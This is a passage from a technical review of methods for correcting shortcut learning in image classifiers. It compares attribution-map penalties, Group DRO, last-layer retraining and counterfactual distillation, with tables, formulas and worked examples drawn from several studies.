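Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this on images with known shortcuts. Each image was a photograph of an animal or vehicle from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with a small greyscale picture of clothing from Fashion-MNIST pasted at a random place on it. The task was to assign the clothing to one of ten classes. In one version of the data the shortcut was a coloured square in the upper left corner, in another it was a type of background that went with the clothing, and in another it was a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. A clean version had no shortcut.

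They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Because they had pasted in the clothing themselves, they had an exact mask $M$ for every image. They added one of four terms to the classification loss. In the table, $x_{\text{obj}}$ is the image with everything except the object replaced by the average colour, $x_{\text{bg}}$ is the image with the object covered, and $q$ is the map of absolute input gradients, scaled to sum to 1.

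| Term | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground-only training | $\ell(f(x_{\text{obj}}),y)$ | Classifying the object without its surroundings |
| Object-removed training | Divergence between $f(x_{\text{bg}})$ and equal probabilities | Being undecided when the object is hidden |
| Outside penalty | $\sum_p(1-M_p)\,q_p$ | Having little of the gradient outside the object |
| Alignment | $1-\cos(q,M)$ | Having a gradient map that matches the object's shape |

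Foreground-only and object-removed training use the mask to change the images that the network learns from, while the outside penalty and alignment act only on its map. The researchers also combined all four terms, giving each the weight that had worked best for it alone. They then ran four tests:

- Accuracy on a shifted test set, where the shortcut was random.
- Foreground-only accuracy and shortcut-only accuracy. The network classifies images that contain just the object, then images that contain just the shortcut.
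- Plausibility, measured as the share of attribution that lies on the object, for six attribution methods.
- Faithfulness, measured by hiding pixels in the order of their attribution and checking when the prediction changes.

Foreground-only accuracy minus shortcut-only accuracy is a simple measure of whether a network relies more on the object or the shortcut. It needs to be read together with the two accuracies, because it can rise even when the network gets worse at recognising clothing. For example, if a correction lowers foreground-only accuracy from 70% to 50% and shortcut-only accuracy from 90% to 40%, the difference rises from −20 to +10 points.

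### Large gains in the map, small gains in accuracy

The outside penalty and alignment raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on the shifted test set by at most 1.6 points. Foreground-only training raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, with smaller gains in plausibility. This fits broader evidence that attribution maps can change a lot while a model's predictions hardly change.

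Some of the gain in plausibility was to be expected, because training had optimised nearly the same quantity that was used to score the networks. Since $q$ sums to 1, the outside penalty equals one minus the share of the gradient on the object, and that share is the plausibility score for gradient maps. The attribution methods that weren't used in training are more informative. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which also use gradients, improved in much the same way. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which don't, improved less and not as consistently. If the networks had largely stopped using the shortcut, we would expect the maps from these three methods to move to the object too.

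Accuracy improved most clearly when the shortcut was strong. No term helped noticeably on clean images, and gains were small when the shortcut matched the class only half the time. Foreground-only training worked best for the coloured square and for backgrounds strongly tied to the class. In these cases the ResNet-18 also became better at classifying the object alone and less dependent on the shortcut. Accuracy on test data that still contained the shortcut often stayed the same or fell, as usually happens when a model stops using a useful clue.

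Object-removed training rarely helped, and where it reduced shortcut-only accuracy, it often reduced foreground-only accuracy too. Using equal probabilities as the target may be part of the reason. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) had tried the same target in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* and found that it worked poorly. They got better results by lowering only the probability of the removed object's class.

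The benefits of the four terms did not add up when all four were used together. The combination improved accuracy in some settings with the coloured square, but it often lowered accuracy on familiar data more than a single term did. Results for the vision transformer supported the same conclusions about accuracy and plausibility, although it could improve less because ordinary training already worked better for it.

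### Why colour shortcuts resisted

A tinted shirt is still tinted after the mask removes its background, so the foreground-only image still contains the shortcut, and training on it still rewards the network for using colour. The outside penalty doesn't prevent this either, because the network can detect the tint from the shirt's own pixels, where the penalty doesn't limit attribution. The two map-based terms were more competitive with foreground-only training here, but mainly because foreground-only training had lost its advantage.

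If a team knows that colour is the shortcut, it can change the colour instead of the surroundings. Chang and colleagues suggest training on copies of each image in random colours, which breaks the link between colour and class without needing a mask.

### Why faithfulness sometimes fell

To measure faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues hid 5% of the pixels at a time, once starting with the highest attributions and once with the lowest. Let $H_i$ be 1 if the network still predicts its original class after $i$ steps of hiding the highest-ranked pixels, and 0 if it does not. Let $L_i$ be the same for hiding the lowest-ranked pixels. The score is

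$$\text{DDS}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-H_i)\Big(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\Big)^3 .$$

The score is high if hiding the pixels that the map marks as important soon changes the prediction, while hiding the others does not. The cubic factor gives the early steps most of the weight.

In the ResNet-18, foreground-only training often lowered the faithfulness score even where it had corrected the network. With the strongest background shortcut, accuracy on the shifted test set and the preference for the object both rose, but faithfulness fell for all six attribution methods. With the strongest coloured square, the combined loss improved shifted accuracy, foreground-only accuracy and plausibility, and lowered shortcut-only accuracy as intended, but it also made the maps less faithful. In the transformer, whose maps were often less faithful to begin with, training more often raised the score.

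Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the map towards the object more than it shifted the network, so the map did not show all of the network's remaining reliance on the shortcut. They also note that a map of the uncorrected network can be very faithful because it highlights the square.

The score can also be lower because the network now uses evidence spread over a larger area, even if the map describes it just as accurately. The formula gives earlier steps more weight. If a network relies on a small square, hiding that square can change the prediction in the first step, but a network that uses a whole shirt may keep its prediction until much more is hidden. Suppose the prediction stays the same for the first four of twenty steps, and that the map ranks the pixels perfectly. The lost steps have a total weight of $1+0.86+0.73+0.61=3.20$ out of a possible 5.51, so the map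 gets only 42% of the maximum score.

### Limits of the experiment

Natural shortcuts are often harder to separate from the object than a square in a corner, and few teams have an exact mask for every image. The experiment also used only the input gradient as the attribution during training. It did not include R4, which was designed to address the weakness in the tanh example.

The outside penalty is also weaker in one respect than the original gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. Like the energy loss, it depends only on a share, not on an absolute amount, so a network can lower it without reducing the gradients on the shortcut. Its weight may also have been too low. Dembinsky and colleagues tried weights from 0.05 to 1, although the unweighted penalty was sometimes only a hundredth of the classification loss. They report that small weights changed the maps and that the effect levelled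 off as the weight increased, but they did not test whether a much larger weight would have changed the networks' behaviour.

They report each term at the weight that gave the highest accuracy on the shifted test set itself. This probably overstates all the accuracy gains, since a team correcting a real model has to choose the weight before the final test. It also makes the weak result for the penalties harder to dismiss, because they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points even at the most favourable weight.

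### Similar results on X-rays and birds

Earlier work had reached a similar conclusion with medical images. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tested the assumption that a network which generalises well has its attributions in the right place. They first used drawings of one or two crosses, with a box in one of the bottom corners as the shortcut. The assumption held for these drawings, as networks whose maps moved from the box to the crosses also did better when the box changed sides.

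They then used two sets of chest X-rays. In the first, the task was to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one hospital collection. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image. In the second, the task was to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients had been X-rayed from the same direction. The masks were boxes that doctors had drawn around the signs of disease. Both test sets reversed the correlation. The table gives the test AUC, then the overlap between the mask and an equal number of pixels with the largest input gradients.

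| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC / overlap | Pneumonia: AUC / overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
| Only images with scrambled surroundings | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.07 |
| Matched activations | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty on the score difference | 0.74 / 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty on log-probabilities | 0.57 / 0.38 | 0.21 / 0.11 |

The matched activations method penalises the distance between the network's internal activations for an image and for a copy with the pixels outside the mask scrambled. On pneumonia it raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, although its maps overlapped slightly less with the doctors' boxes than before. The penalty on the difference between the two class scores gave the best overlap, but its AUC of 0.49 is no better than guessing. The last row is weak evidence about the penalty of Ross and colleagues, because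 the automatic search for settings chose the smallest available weight, 0.0001, at which the penalty can hardly have had any effect.

The mismatch arises partly because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. A filter learned from the lungs can also respond to a shoulder, which puts attribution outside the mask even if training never rewarded using shoulders. A shortcut can also lie inside the mask, as with the tinted shirt. The direction of an X-ray changes how the whole chest looks, including the lungs, so no box around the disease can exclude it. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used a few thousand images per task and reversed the correlation completely, so results might differ in milder cases.

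They also checked how much their results depended on shifted validation data. When the validation images had the same correlation as the training images and every penalty had a weight of 1, none of the penalties improved on ordinary training for pneumonia (AUCs of 0.33 to 0.37, against 0.37 for ordinary training).

Chang and colleagues found an especially clear mismatch on Waterbirds. They compared a gradient penalty with training on altered images, and tested the networks separately on birds in their usual surroundings and on the opposite background. The map score in the table measures how well the attributions separate the bird from the background, where 100 is perfect.

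| Training | Map score, opposite background | Accuracy, usual background | Accuracy, opposite background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.8 | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| Gradient penalty, weight 10 | 55.0 | 98.4% | 77.6% |
| Gradient penalty, weight 1,000 | 57.7 | 97.6% | 72.4% |
| Added images with the bird painted out | 48.4 | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Added images with a random background | 50.6 | 98.4% | 80.7% |
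| Both kinds of image and the penalty | 50.2 | 94.8% | 90.6% |

The network trained with the strongest penalty had the best maps but the lowest accuracy on opposite backgrounds, so map quality would have been a poor way to choose among these networks. Painting out the bird raised accuracy on those backgrounds by more than nine points but left the map score almost unchanged.

### When plausible maps go with correct answers

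*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) argues that plausibility does predict accuracy, provided that the map is also faithful. The paper studies visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture but can often guess the answer from the wording of the question. Ying and colleagues were cautious about claims of better reasoning because *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) had found that training on random highlights improved these models about as much as training on human ones. The gains came from a general effect that kept the models from overfitting to the wording, not from looking at the right part of the picture.

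The four terms that Dembinsky and colleagues tested come from Ying and colleagues. In the original version, the input is a list of objects that a detector found in the picture, and each object gets one attribution score. The table shows results on computer-drawn scenes, where the relevant objects are known exactly. The shifted test set has a different mix of question types from the training set. Plausibility is the rank correlation with the human scores, multiplied by 100.

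| Training | Accuracy, shifted test set | Accuracy with relevant objects only | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 48.8% | 28.8 |
| Random objects hidden | 39.1% | 73.6% | 17.3 |
| Relevant objects only | 40.9% | 76.9% | 16.3 |
| Outside penalty | 38.9% | 45.3% | 28.6 |
| Alignment | 41.6% | 61.2% | 37.2 |
| All four terms | 43.8% | 76.7% | 22.7 |

The combined method was the most accurate. Its gain depended on the human annotations, since its accuracy fell to 33.3%, below ordinary training, when random highlights replaced them. But its maps were less plausible than those of the model trained on labels alone, and across all the models average plausibility correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19).

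Ying and colleagues found a clearer pattern across about four million individual predictions. Among those with the most faithful maps, the model was right about 90% of the time when the map was as plausible as possible, and about 12.5% of the time when it was as implausible as possible. Among those with unfaithful maps, plausibility had almost no relationship with being right. This makes sense, because a faithful map that highlights the wrong object means the model used the wrong object. But this correlation doesn't prove that making a map more plausible will correct the answer.

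They also tested whether such measurements can replace a shifted test set. Across many models, accuracy on familiar data correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on shifted data. Accuracy with only the relevant objects (the same idea as foreground-only accuracy) correlated at 0.33, and adding it and two related measures to ordinary accuracy did not improve the prediction. The shift was mainly in the questions, which may be why image-based measures were poor predictors of accuracy on the shifted data.

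### Where the studies agree and differ

Dembinsky, Viviano, Ying and their colleagues all found that a more plausible map is not enough to conclude that a model generalises better, but they draw different lessons from this. Viviano and colleagues doubt that saliency maps are a valid way to diagnose overfitting. Ying and colleagues would keep the maps but check their faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues found that faithfulness could fall while a network improved, so they treat it as one more property to measure rather than proof of a correction. Their result doesn't contradict the pattern in single predictions, because they compared whole networks before and after training.

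Alignment gave the largest gain of any single term in visual question answering, 4.8 points, but only small and inconsistent gains on the clothing images. The form of the input may explain the difference. When each object is a separate item with a single score, the model has to distinguish relevant from irrelevant objects to match the human scores. A map over thousands of pixels can match a mask in many more ways, including some in which the model still uses the shortcut.

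### When attribution penalties help

A penalty is most worth using when the shortcut is strong. On the heart X-rays, the penalty on the score difference raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.74 when the disease was correlated with the hospital, but only from 0.93 to 0.94 when it was not. Penalties can also work on natural images. Chang and colleagues trained networks to recognise animals in pictures from automatic cameras and tested them on pictures from new locations. The gradient penalty raised the AUC from 70.2 to 72.2, more than any single way of altering the images did. Combining the penalty with altered images raised it to 74.0, so the two methods seem to have corrected different mistakes.

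The masks must also be accurate, covering the object and leaving out the shortcut. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) added random noise to the maps that guided training. Very slight noise had little effect, but heavy noise clearly lowered performance. Replacing Grad-CAM with less noisy attribution methods raised accuracy on data from other sources. With SmoothGrad, for example, accuracy on one collection rose from 39.0% to 44.5%. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) describes a method that trains a second network to produce the masks, and reports better performance under shift and more faithful maps.

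The most favourable evidence comes from a task where physics determines what the map should look like. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained networks to find the tip of a crack in a metal sheet from measurements of how the surface moves under load. Ordinary networks tended to rely on the path of the crack, where the measurements contain artefacts. Fracture mechanics gives a formula for the stress around the tip, so they used the calculated stress field as the target for the map. For comparison, they trained other networks towards deliberately misleading targets in the corners of the image, with ten networks for each target.

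| Target for the map | Validation loss | Reliability, unfamiliar data | Faithfulness error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stress region, all or nothing | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.51, 0.36 |
| High-stress region, graded | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47, 0.31 |
| Square in one corner | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.47, 0.59 |
| Two corners, graded | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.52, 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Both physical targets lowered the validation loss and made the maps more faithful, while the misleading targets made the maps less faithful. But on data from a larger specimen under different loads, only the all-or-nothing version of the stress field improved reliability. The graded version reduced reliability to 0.67 (standard deviation 0.28 between networks), so a target based on sound physics can still make a model less reliable.

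These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Talies and colleagues picked each network at the point in training where its validation score was best. Reliability is also a limited measure, because it is the share of images in which the network marks exactly one connected region, whether or not that region is at the tip.

The misleading targets support the original objection too. Networks trained to highlight an empty corner found cracks about as well as networks without a target, or slightly better. Talies and colleagues think this is because any target away from the crack path discouraged the networks from using the artefacts on that path. Without this comparison, someone could easily have credited that part of the improvement to the physics. Talies and colleagues add that few tasks have a theory from which to calculate a target.

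## Choosing a correction and testing the result

Some corrections don't use attribution maps, and a method that does is worth the extra work only if it outperforms them. The corrections a team can try depend mostly on its labels, because many require labels that identify the images containing the shortcut.

### Corrections without attribution maps

The simplest correction is to edit the feature out of the data and retrain, for example by cropping out a hospital tag. This works if an edit can remove the feature without altering the evidence the network should use. Gender in a portrait is much harder to remove, since it shows in the hair, chin, eyebrows and make-up.

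Discarding images until all groups are the same size needs no editing, but it can remove most of the data. If 98% of each class in a set of 1,000 images follows the shortcut pattern, the four groups contain 490, 10, 10 and 490 images, and balancing them leaves 40 in total.

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), from Sagawa and colleagues, keeps all the images. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, whereas Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

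$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$. Jumping to the worst group at every step can make training unstable, so the algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$ and adjusts the weights gradually. It multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell_g}$, where $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ a step size, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and trains the network on the weighted loss. Suppose four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each, one has a loss of 2 and the others have 0.1. With $\eta=0.5$, one update of all four raises the struggling group's weight to 0.46.

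Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the rare images. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so the highest loss no longer identifies a group that needs more training. With the usual settings, Group DRO reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group of CelebA portraits, the same as ordinary training. When Sagawa and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1, it reached 86.7%. Strong weight decay didn't help on its own, and lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training to 37.8%.

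Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. On Waterbirds, this gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 images and 0.03 to the loss of a group of 3,500. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

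The next table compares Group DRO with drawing training examples equally often from every group, after tuning both. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. In the MNLI sentence pairs, the shortcut is a negation word such as "never", which often appears in contradictory pairs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
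| CelebA, hair colour | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on the two image sets and was easier to set up. On the sentence pairs, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasised one rare group.

Group DRO needs a shortcut label for every training image, while last-layer retraining (the deep feature reweighting described earlier) needs these labels only for a small set with the same number of images from each group. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposed this method on the assumption that a network that relies on a shortcut has usually learned the real features too, but its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight.

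The images in the balanced set should be new to the network. For the last layer's weights $W_k$ for class $k$, the gradient of the usual loss on one image is

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial W_k}=(p_k-y_k)\,a,$$

where $a$ is the input to the layer, $p_k$ the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. If the network has memorised an image and gives its true class a probability of 0.999, the factor in front of $a$ is only $-0.001$. Retraining on such images changes almost nothing, even if the groups are perfectly balanced.

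### Edited images judged by a teacher

If a group has hardly any images, neither reweighting nor balancing can show the network how varied that group is. Counterfactual knowledge distillation creates new images for it. A counterfactual here is an image edited just enough to change a model's prediction. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes the procedure:

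1. For each image, generate a counterfactual that the faulty model, called the student, assigns to another class.
2. Ask a teacher, who can be a person or another model, whether the edited image really belongs to that class.
3. If it does not, the edit changed the shortcut and left the real feature alone. Add the edited image to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the student, and repeat if necessary.

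Suppose a student model has learned to recognise smiles by a bold watermark. To turn a serious face into a "smiling" one, the generator makes the watermark bolder and leaves the mouth unchanged. The teacher labels the new image "not smiling". This adds a serious face with a bold watermark to the training data, where that combination was very rare.

If the edit changed the mouth, the 2023 version adds the image with its new label. Delzer and Bender discard such images in their replication because these images mostly enlarge groups that are already large.

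The edited images have to look real, because a tiny pattern of noise can also change a network's prediction but would reveal nothing about the shortcut. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses a generator built on a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step. The generator follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the student and changes one feature at a time. It blocks changes it has already made, so the next edit of the same image must change a different feature.

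The choice of generator matters a lot. On tissue images from two hospitals, correction with this generator raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, but three older generators left it at 48.4% to 55.3%. When Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher with one that answered at random, the student's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the benefit doesn't come simply from having more images.

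Choosing the best version of the student is difficult if the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images. The method uses feedback accuracy instead:

$$\text{feedback accuracy}=\frac{\text{counterfactuals that the teacher accepts}}{\text{all counterfactuals}} .$$

A high score means that changing the student's prediction usually requires changing the real feature. The score needs no shortcut labels, but it is only as reliable as the teacher. A teacher with the same shortcut would also mistake the bold watermark for a smile, so the score would be high even though the student relies on the watermark.

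### The April 2026 replication

Delzer and Bender compared five corrections with very little data. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each of nine datasets and applied every correction to the same trained network. Besides the synthetic squares, the datasets were:

- Smiling: portraits in which the opacity of a watermark goes with smiling.
- Blond: portraits in which gender goes with hair colour.
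- Camelyon17: tissue images with or without breast cancer, from two hospitals whose slides have different colour casts.
- Follicles: 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, where size is the shortcut. They used this set as it was.

They made two versions of each of the other four, and each version has 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class follows the shortcut pattern, giving a correlation coefficient of 0.96. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two values of the shortcut and only the other is skewed. Every minority group has 8 training and 2 validation images.

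The table gives average group accuracy on test data. Projection deletes the shortcut's direction from the activations, and RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity along that direction. Every method except distillation received correct shortcut labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Distillation | RR-ClArC | Projection | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
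| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
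| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

Distillation did best on six of the nine datasets and was the only method that helped much on Blond, where the shortcut is the most complex. Its lead over last-layer retraining on Follicles means little, because the test set has only about 150 images and one or two of them could account for the difference.

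On asymmetric Camelyon17, last-layer retraining gave the highest average group accuracy, while distillation had no effect on that measure. Distillation lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, whereas Group DRO raised it to 75.6% and last-layer retraining to 60.5%. Delzer and Bender inspected the edited tissue images but couldn't find what had gone wrong. Few people outside pathology could, so a team using distillation in a specialised field needs an expert to check the edits as well as label them.

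The table is not a reliable general ranking. Bender helped to develop distillation, the winning method, so the study is not an independent test of it. The teacher was a network trained on data with equal groups, which none of the other methods used. Delzer and Bender intended this network as a stand-in for a human expert, but a team that already had such a network could use it in place of the faulty one. A human teacher would have to judge 4,000 pictures, four edits for each of 1,000 images. Bender and colleagues found that a human teacher improved the model on the squares, but telling a dark square from a bright one is much easier than diagnosing cancer.

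The study also put the competing methods at a disadvantage. Last-layer retraining used only 32 images on every dataset except Follicles. These came from the training data, so the network usually classified all of them correctly before retraining began. Delzer and Bender left out the separate data recommended for this method so that all methods would start from the same network and images. On Follicles, last-layer retraining used 372 images, which the network had not fully memorised, and came second. Group DRO is normally used from the start of training, but here it was applied to a network that had already memorised its rare images.

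Most figures for the symmetric datasets are identical in the two papers, so the 2025 paper is not a second confirmation. The main exception is last-layer retraining, for which Bender and colleagues report 71.9% on symmetric Camelyon17 and 73.3% on Follicles, compared with 63.2% and 82.7% in the replication. The same method's results differ by about nine points between two papers from the same group, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

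Delzer and Bender conclude that corrections based on explanations generally outperform other corrections. However, none of the three explanation-based corrections they tested trains a model on its attribution maps. Distillation uses edited images, and the other two use a direction in the activations. Their results are therefore not evidence for or against penalising input attributions.

### When SpRAy has to supply the labels

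In practice, the shortcut may be unlabelled, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. Automatic clustering hardly ever gave usable labels, probably because the groups differed so much in size. Delzer and Bender had to draw the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots of the maps, after trying many layers and settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have got the same labels.

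The labels were nearly perfect for the squares but much worse elsewhere. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images in the group of serious faces with an opaque watermark, but only 6 of them belonged there. On Blond, the maps often clustered by background colour instead of gender. On Camelyon17, some clusters reflected a black bar that happened to appear in only one class.

SpRAy produced no labels good enough for a correction on Blond or on symmetric Camelyon17. Delzer and Bender write that they also left out symmetric Smiling, but their tables include results for it and not for the asymmetric version, so they must have dropped that one instead. Each cell below gives average group accuracy with correct labels, then with SpRAy's.

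| Dataset | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Projection | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1% / 52.1% | 61.3% / 64.2% | 78.6% / 76.1% | 79.6% / 86.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9% / 68.8% | 77.1% / 76.8% | 85.2% / 76.2% | 92.4% / 90.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5% / 54.0% | 56.3% / 59.6% | 65.9% / 64.6% | 68.7% / 57.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8% / 77.5% | 81.0% / 77.0% | 81.5% / 76.5% | 75.1% / 75.8% |
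| Follicles | 82.7% / 76.1% | 79.2% / 73.5% | 76.6% / 78.3% | 79.8% / 68.8% |

Most results got worse, as expected. RR-ClArC on Follicles fell below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Only Group DRO and projection improved on the uncorrected network in every run with either kind of label, though sometimes by a point or less. But RR-ClArC gained seven points on symmetric Squares. The two sets of labels are almost the same there, so the gain can't come from better labels and more likely reflects chance in the choice of settings.

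### Choosing settings with two validation images

Projection and RR-ClArC have many settings, such as which layer to use and how to compute the vector. Delzer and Bender picked the combination with the highest average group accuracy on the validation data. When a minority group has only two validation images, misclassifying one of them lowers this average by 12.5 points.

A long search makes this worse, because a poor setting can get a perfect validation score by chance and be chosen over a good one. Suppose a poor setting classifies 30% of minority images correctly. A symmetric dataset has four minority images in its validation set, so the chance that the setting gets all four right is $0.3^4$, or 0.8%. If a team tries 100 such settings and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 56%. A good setting that classifies 80% of minority images correctly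 has only a 41% chance of getting all four right.

Something like this seems to have happened in the replication. For projection on Follicles, the chosen setting scored 76.6% on the test data, but computing the vector differently, with no other change, would have given 81.1%. For RR-ClArC on symmetric Smiling with SpRAy's labels, one of the 20 settings with the best validation scores would have nearly matched the result with correct labels, but it wasn't chosen because another setting scored higher on the mislabelled validation images. Group DRO has few settings to tune, which probably made its results steadier.

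A team with so few minority images should therefore compare only a handful of settings, chosen in advance. New labelled images from the rare groups are probably worth more in the validation set than another hundred settings. To measure an accuracy near 80% to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, takes

$$n\approx\frac{1.96^2\times0.8\times0.2}{0.1^2}\approx 62$$

images in that group. Halving the margin takes about four times as many.

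### Side effects of a correction

Correcting one shortcut can strengthen another, as Zhiheng Li and colleagues reported in 2023. A third feature in the linear example shows how. Let the real feature be $x_1=y+\text{noise}$ with variance 1, and let two shortcuts have the same form, $x_2$ with variance 0.25 and $x_3$ with variance 0.5. The noises are independent. Least squares then gives each feature a weight proportional to one over its variance:

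$$w_i=\frac{1/v_i}{1+\sum_j 1/v_j}.$$

The weights on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 0.125, 0.5 and 0.25. If a correction removes $x_2$ completely, refitting the model doubles the weight on the real feature, $x_1$, to 0.25, but also doubles the weight on the second shortcut, $x_3$, to 0.5.

| Test data | Correct, before the correction | Correct, after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 99.6% | 95.8% |
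| First shortcut reversed | 35.3% | 95.8% |
| Second shortcut reversed | 87.2% | 28.2% |

A team that tested only the first shortcut would see accuracy rise from 35.3% to 95.8% and conclude that the correction had worked. At a hospital where the second shortcut reverses, the corrected model would be far worse than the original. The accidental clusters on Blond and Camelyon17 show that real datasets can contain extra features that nobody planted. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features, so nobody knows whether correcting for gender or colour cast made the networks rely more on the extra features.

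Removing a feature can also lower accuracy, as Khani and Liang reported in 2021. Some loss is unavoidable on data where the shortcut still works, but accuracy can also fall when the training set is too small for the model to learn all the real features. Suppose that every waterbird in a small training set shows its beak, has its feet hidden and has water behind it. The model adds up the weights of the features present in an image, and the sum should be 1 for a waterbird. Many combinations of weights fit, and weight decay favours the smallest, which is 0.5 for beak, 0 for feet and 0.5 for water. If the water input is removed, the beak gets 1 and the feet still get 0.

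For a waterbird on land with a visible beak, removing the model's reliance on water raises the score from 0.5 to 1. But for a waterbird on water with only its feet visible, the score falls from 0.5 to 0, because the model never learned about feet and the original score came entirely from the water.

Average group accuracy can rise while worst-group accuracy falls. In the replication, Group DRO raised average group accuracy on symmetric Smiling from 51.3% to 56.3% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%. On symmetric Blond, last-layer retraining raised the average slightly but lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%.

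### Which method fits which situation

The choice of correction depends mainly on whether the team can name the shortcut, whether the shortcut occupies a separate region of the image, and how many images lack the usual pairing of shortcut and label. The table gives a starting point for each case. The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others, so equal sampling is worth running alongside any other method whenever group labels exist.

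| What the team knows about the shortcut | Labels it has | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|
| An edit can remove or randomise it without harming the real evidence | None, if the same edit suits every image | Edit the data and retrain |
| Known, with at least dozens of training images in every group | Shortcut label for every training image | Equal sampling, then Group DRO with strong weight decay |
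| Known, and the network has probably learned the real features too | Shortcut labels on a separate set, ideally with a few hundred images per group | Last-layer retraining |
| Known, in a place apart from the real evidence | Masks on some images | Gradient penalty, or R4 if the feature is either clearly present or clearly absent |
| Known, in the same pixels as the real evidence | Shortcut labels within one class | RR-ClArC, or projection if there is no time to tune it |
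| Known or suspected, with an empty or nearly empty group | No shortcut labels, but an expert who can judge edited images | Counterfactual distillation, after checking that the edits look real |
| Unknown, but probably outside the object | Boxes on a small share of the images | Training with the energy loss |
| Unknown, and possibly anywhere | None | No correction yet: search the maps and confirm a suspect first |

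When methods fit equally well, the choice between them can depend on how much computation they need. In the replication, retraining the last layer took a few passes through its small dataset, and fine-tuning after projection usually took one or two minutes. RR-ClArC sometimes needed more than 200 passes for each setting, and Group DRO often needed several hundred but never took more than two hours. Distillation needed the most computation because it has to train a generator and edit every image.

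### Acceptance tests

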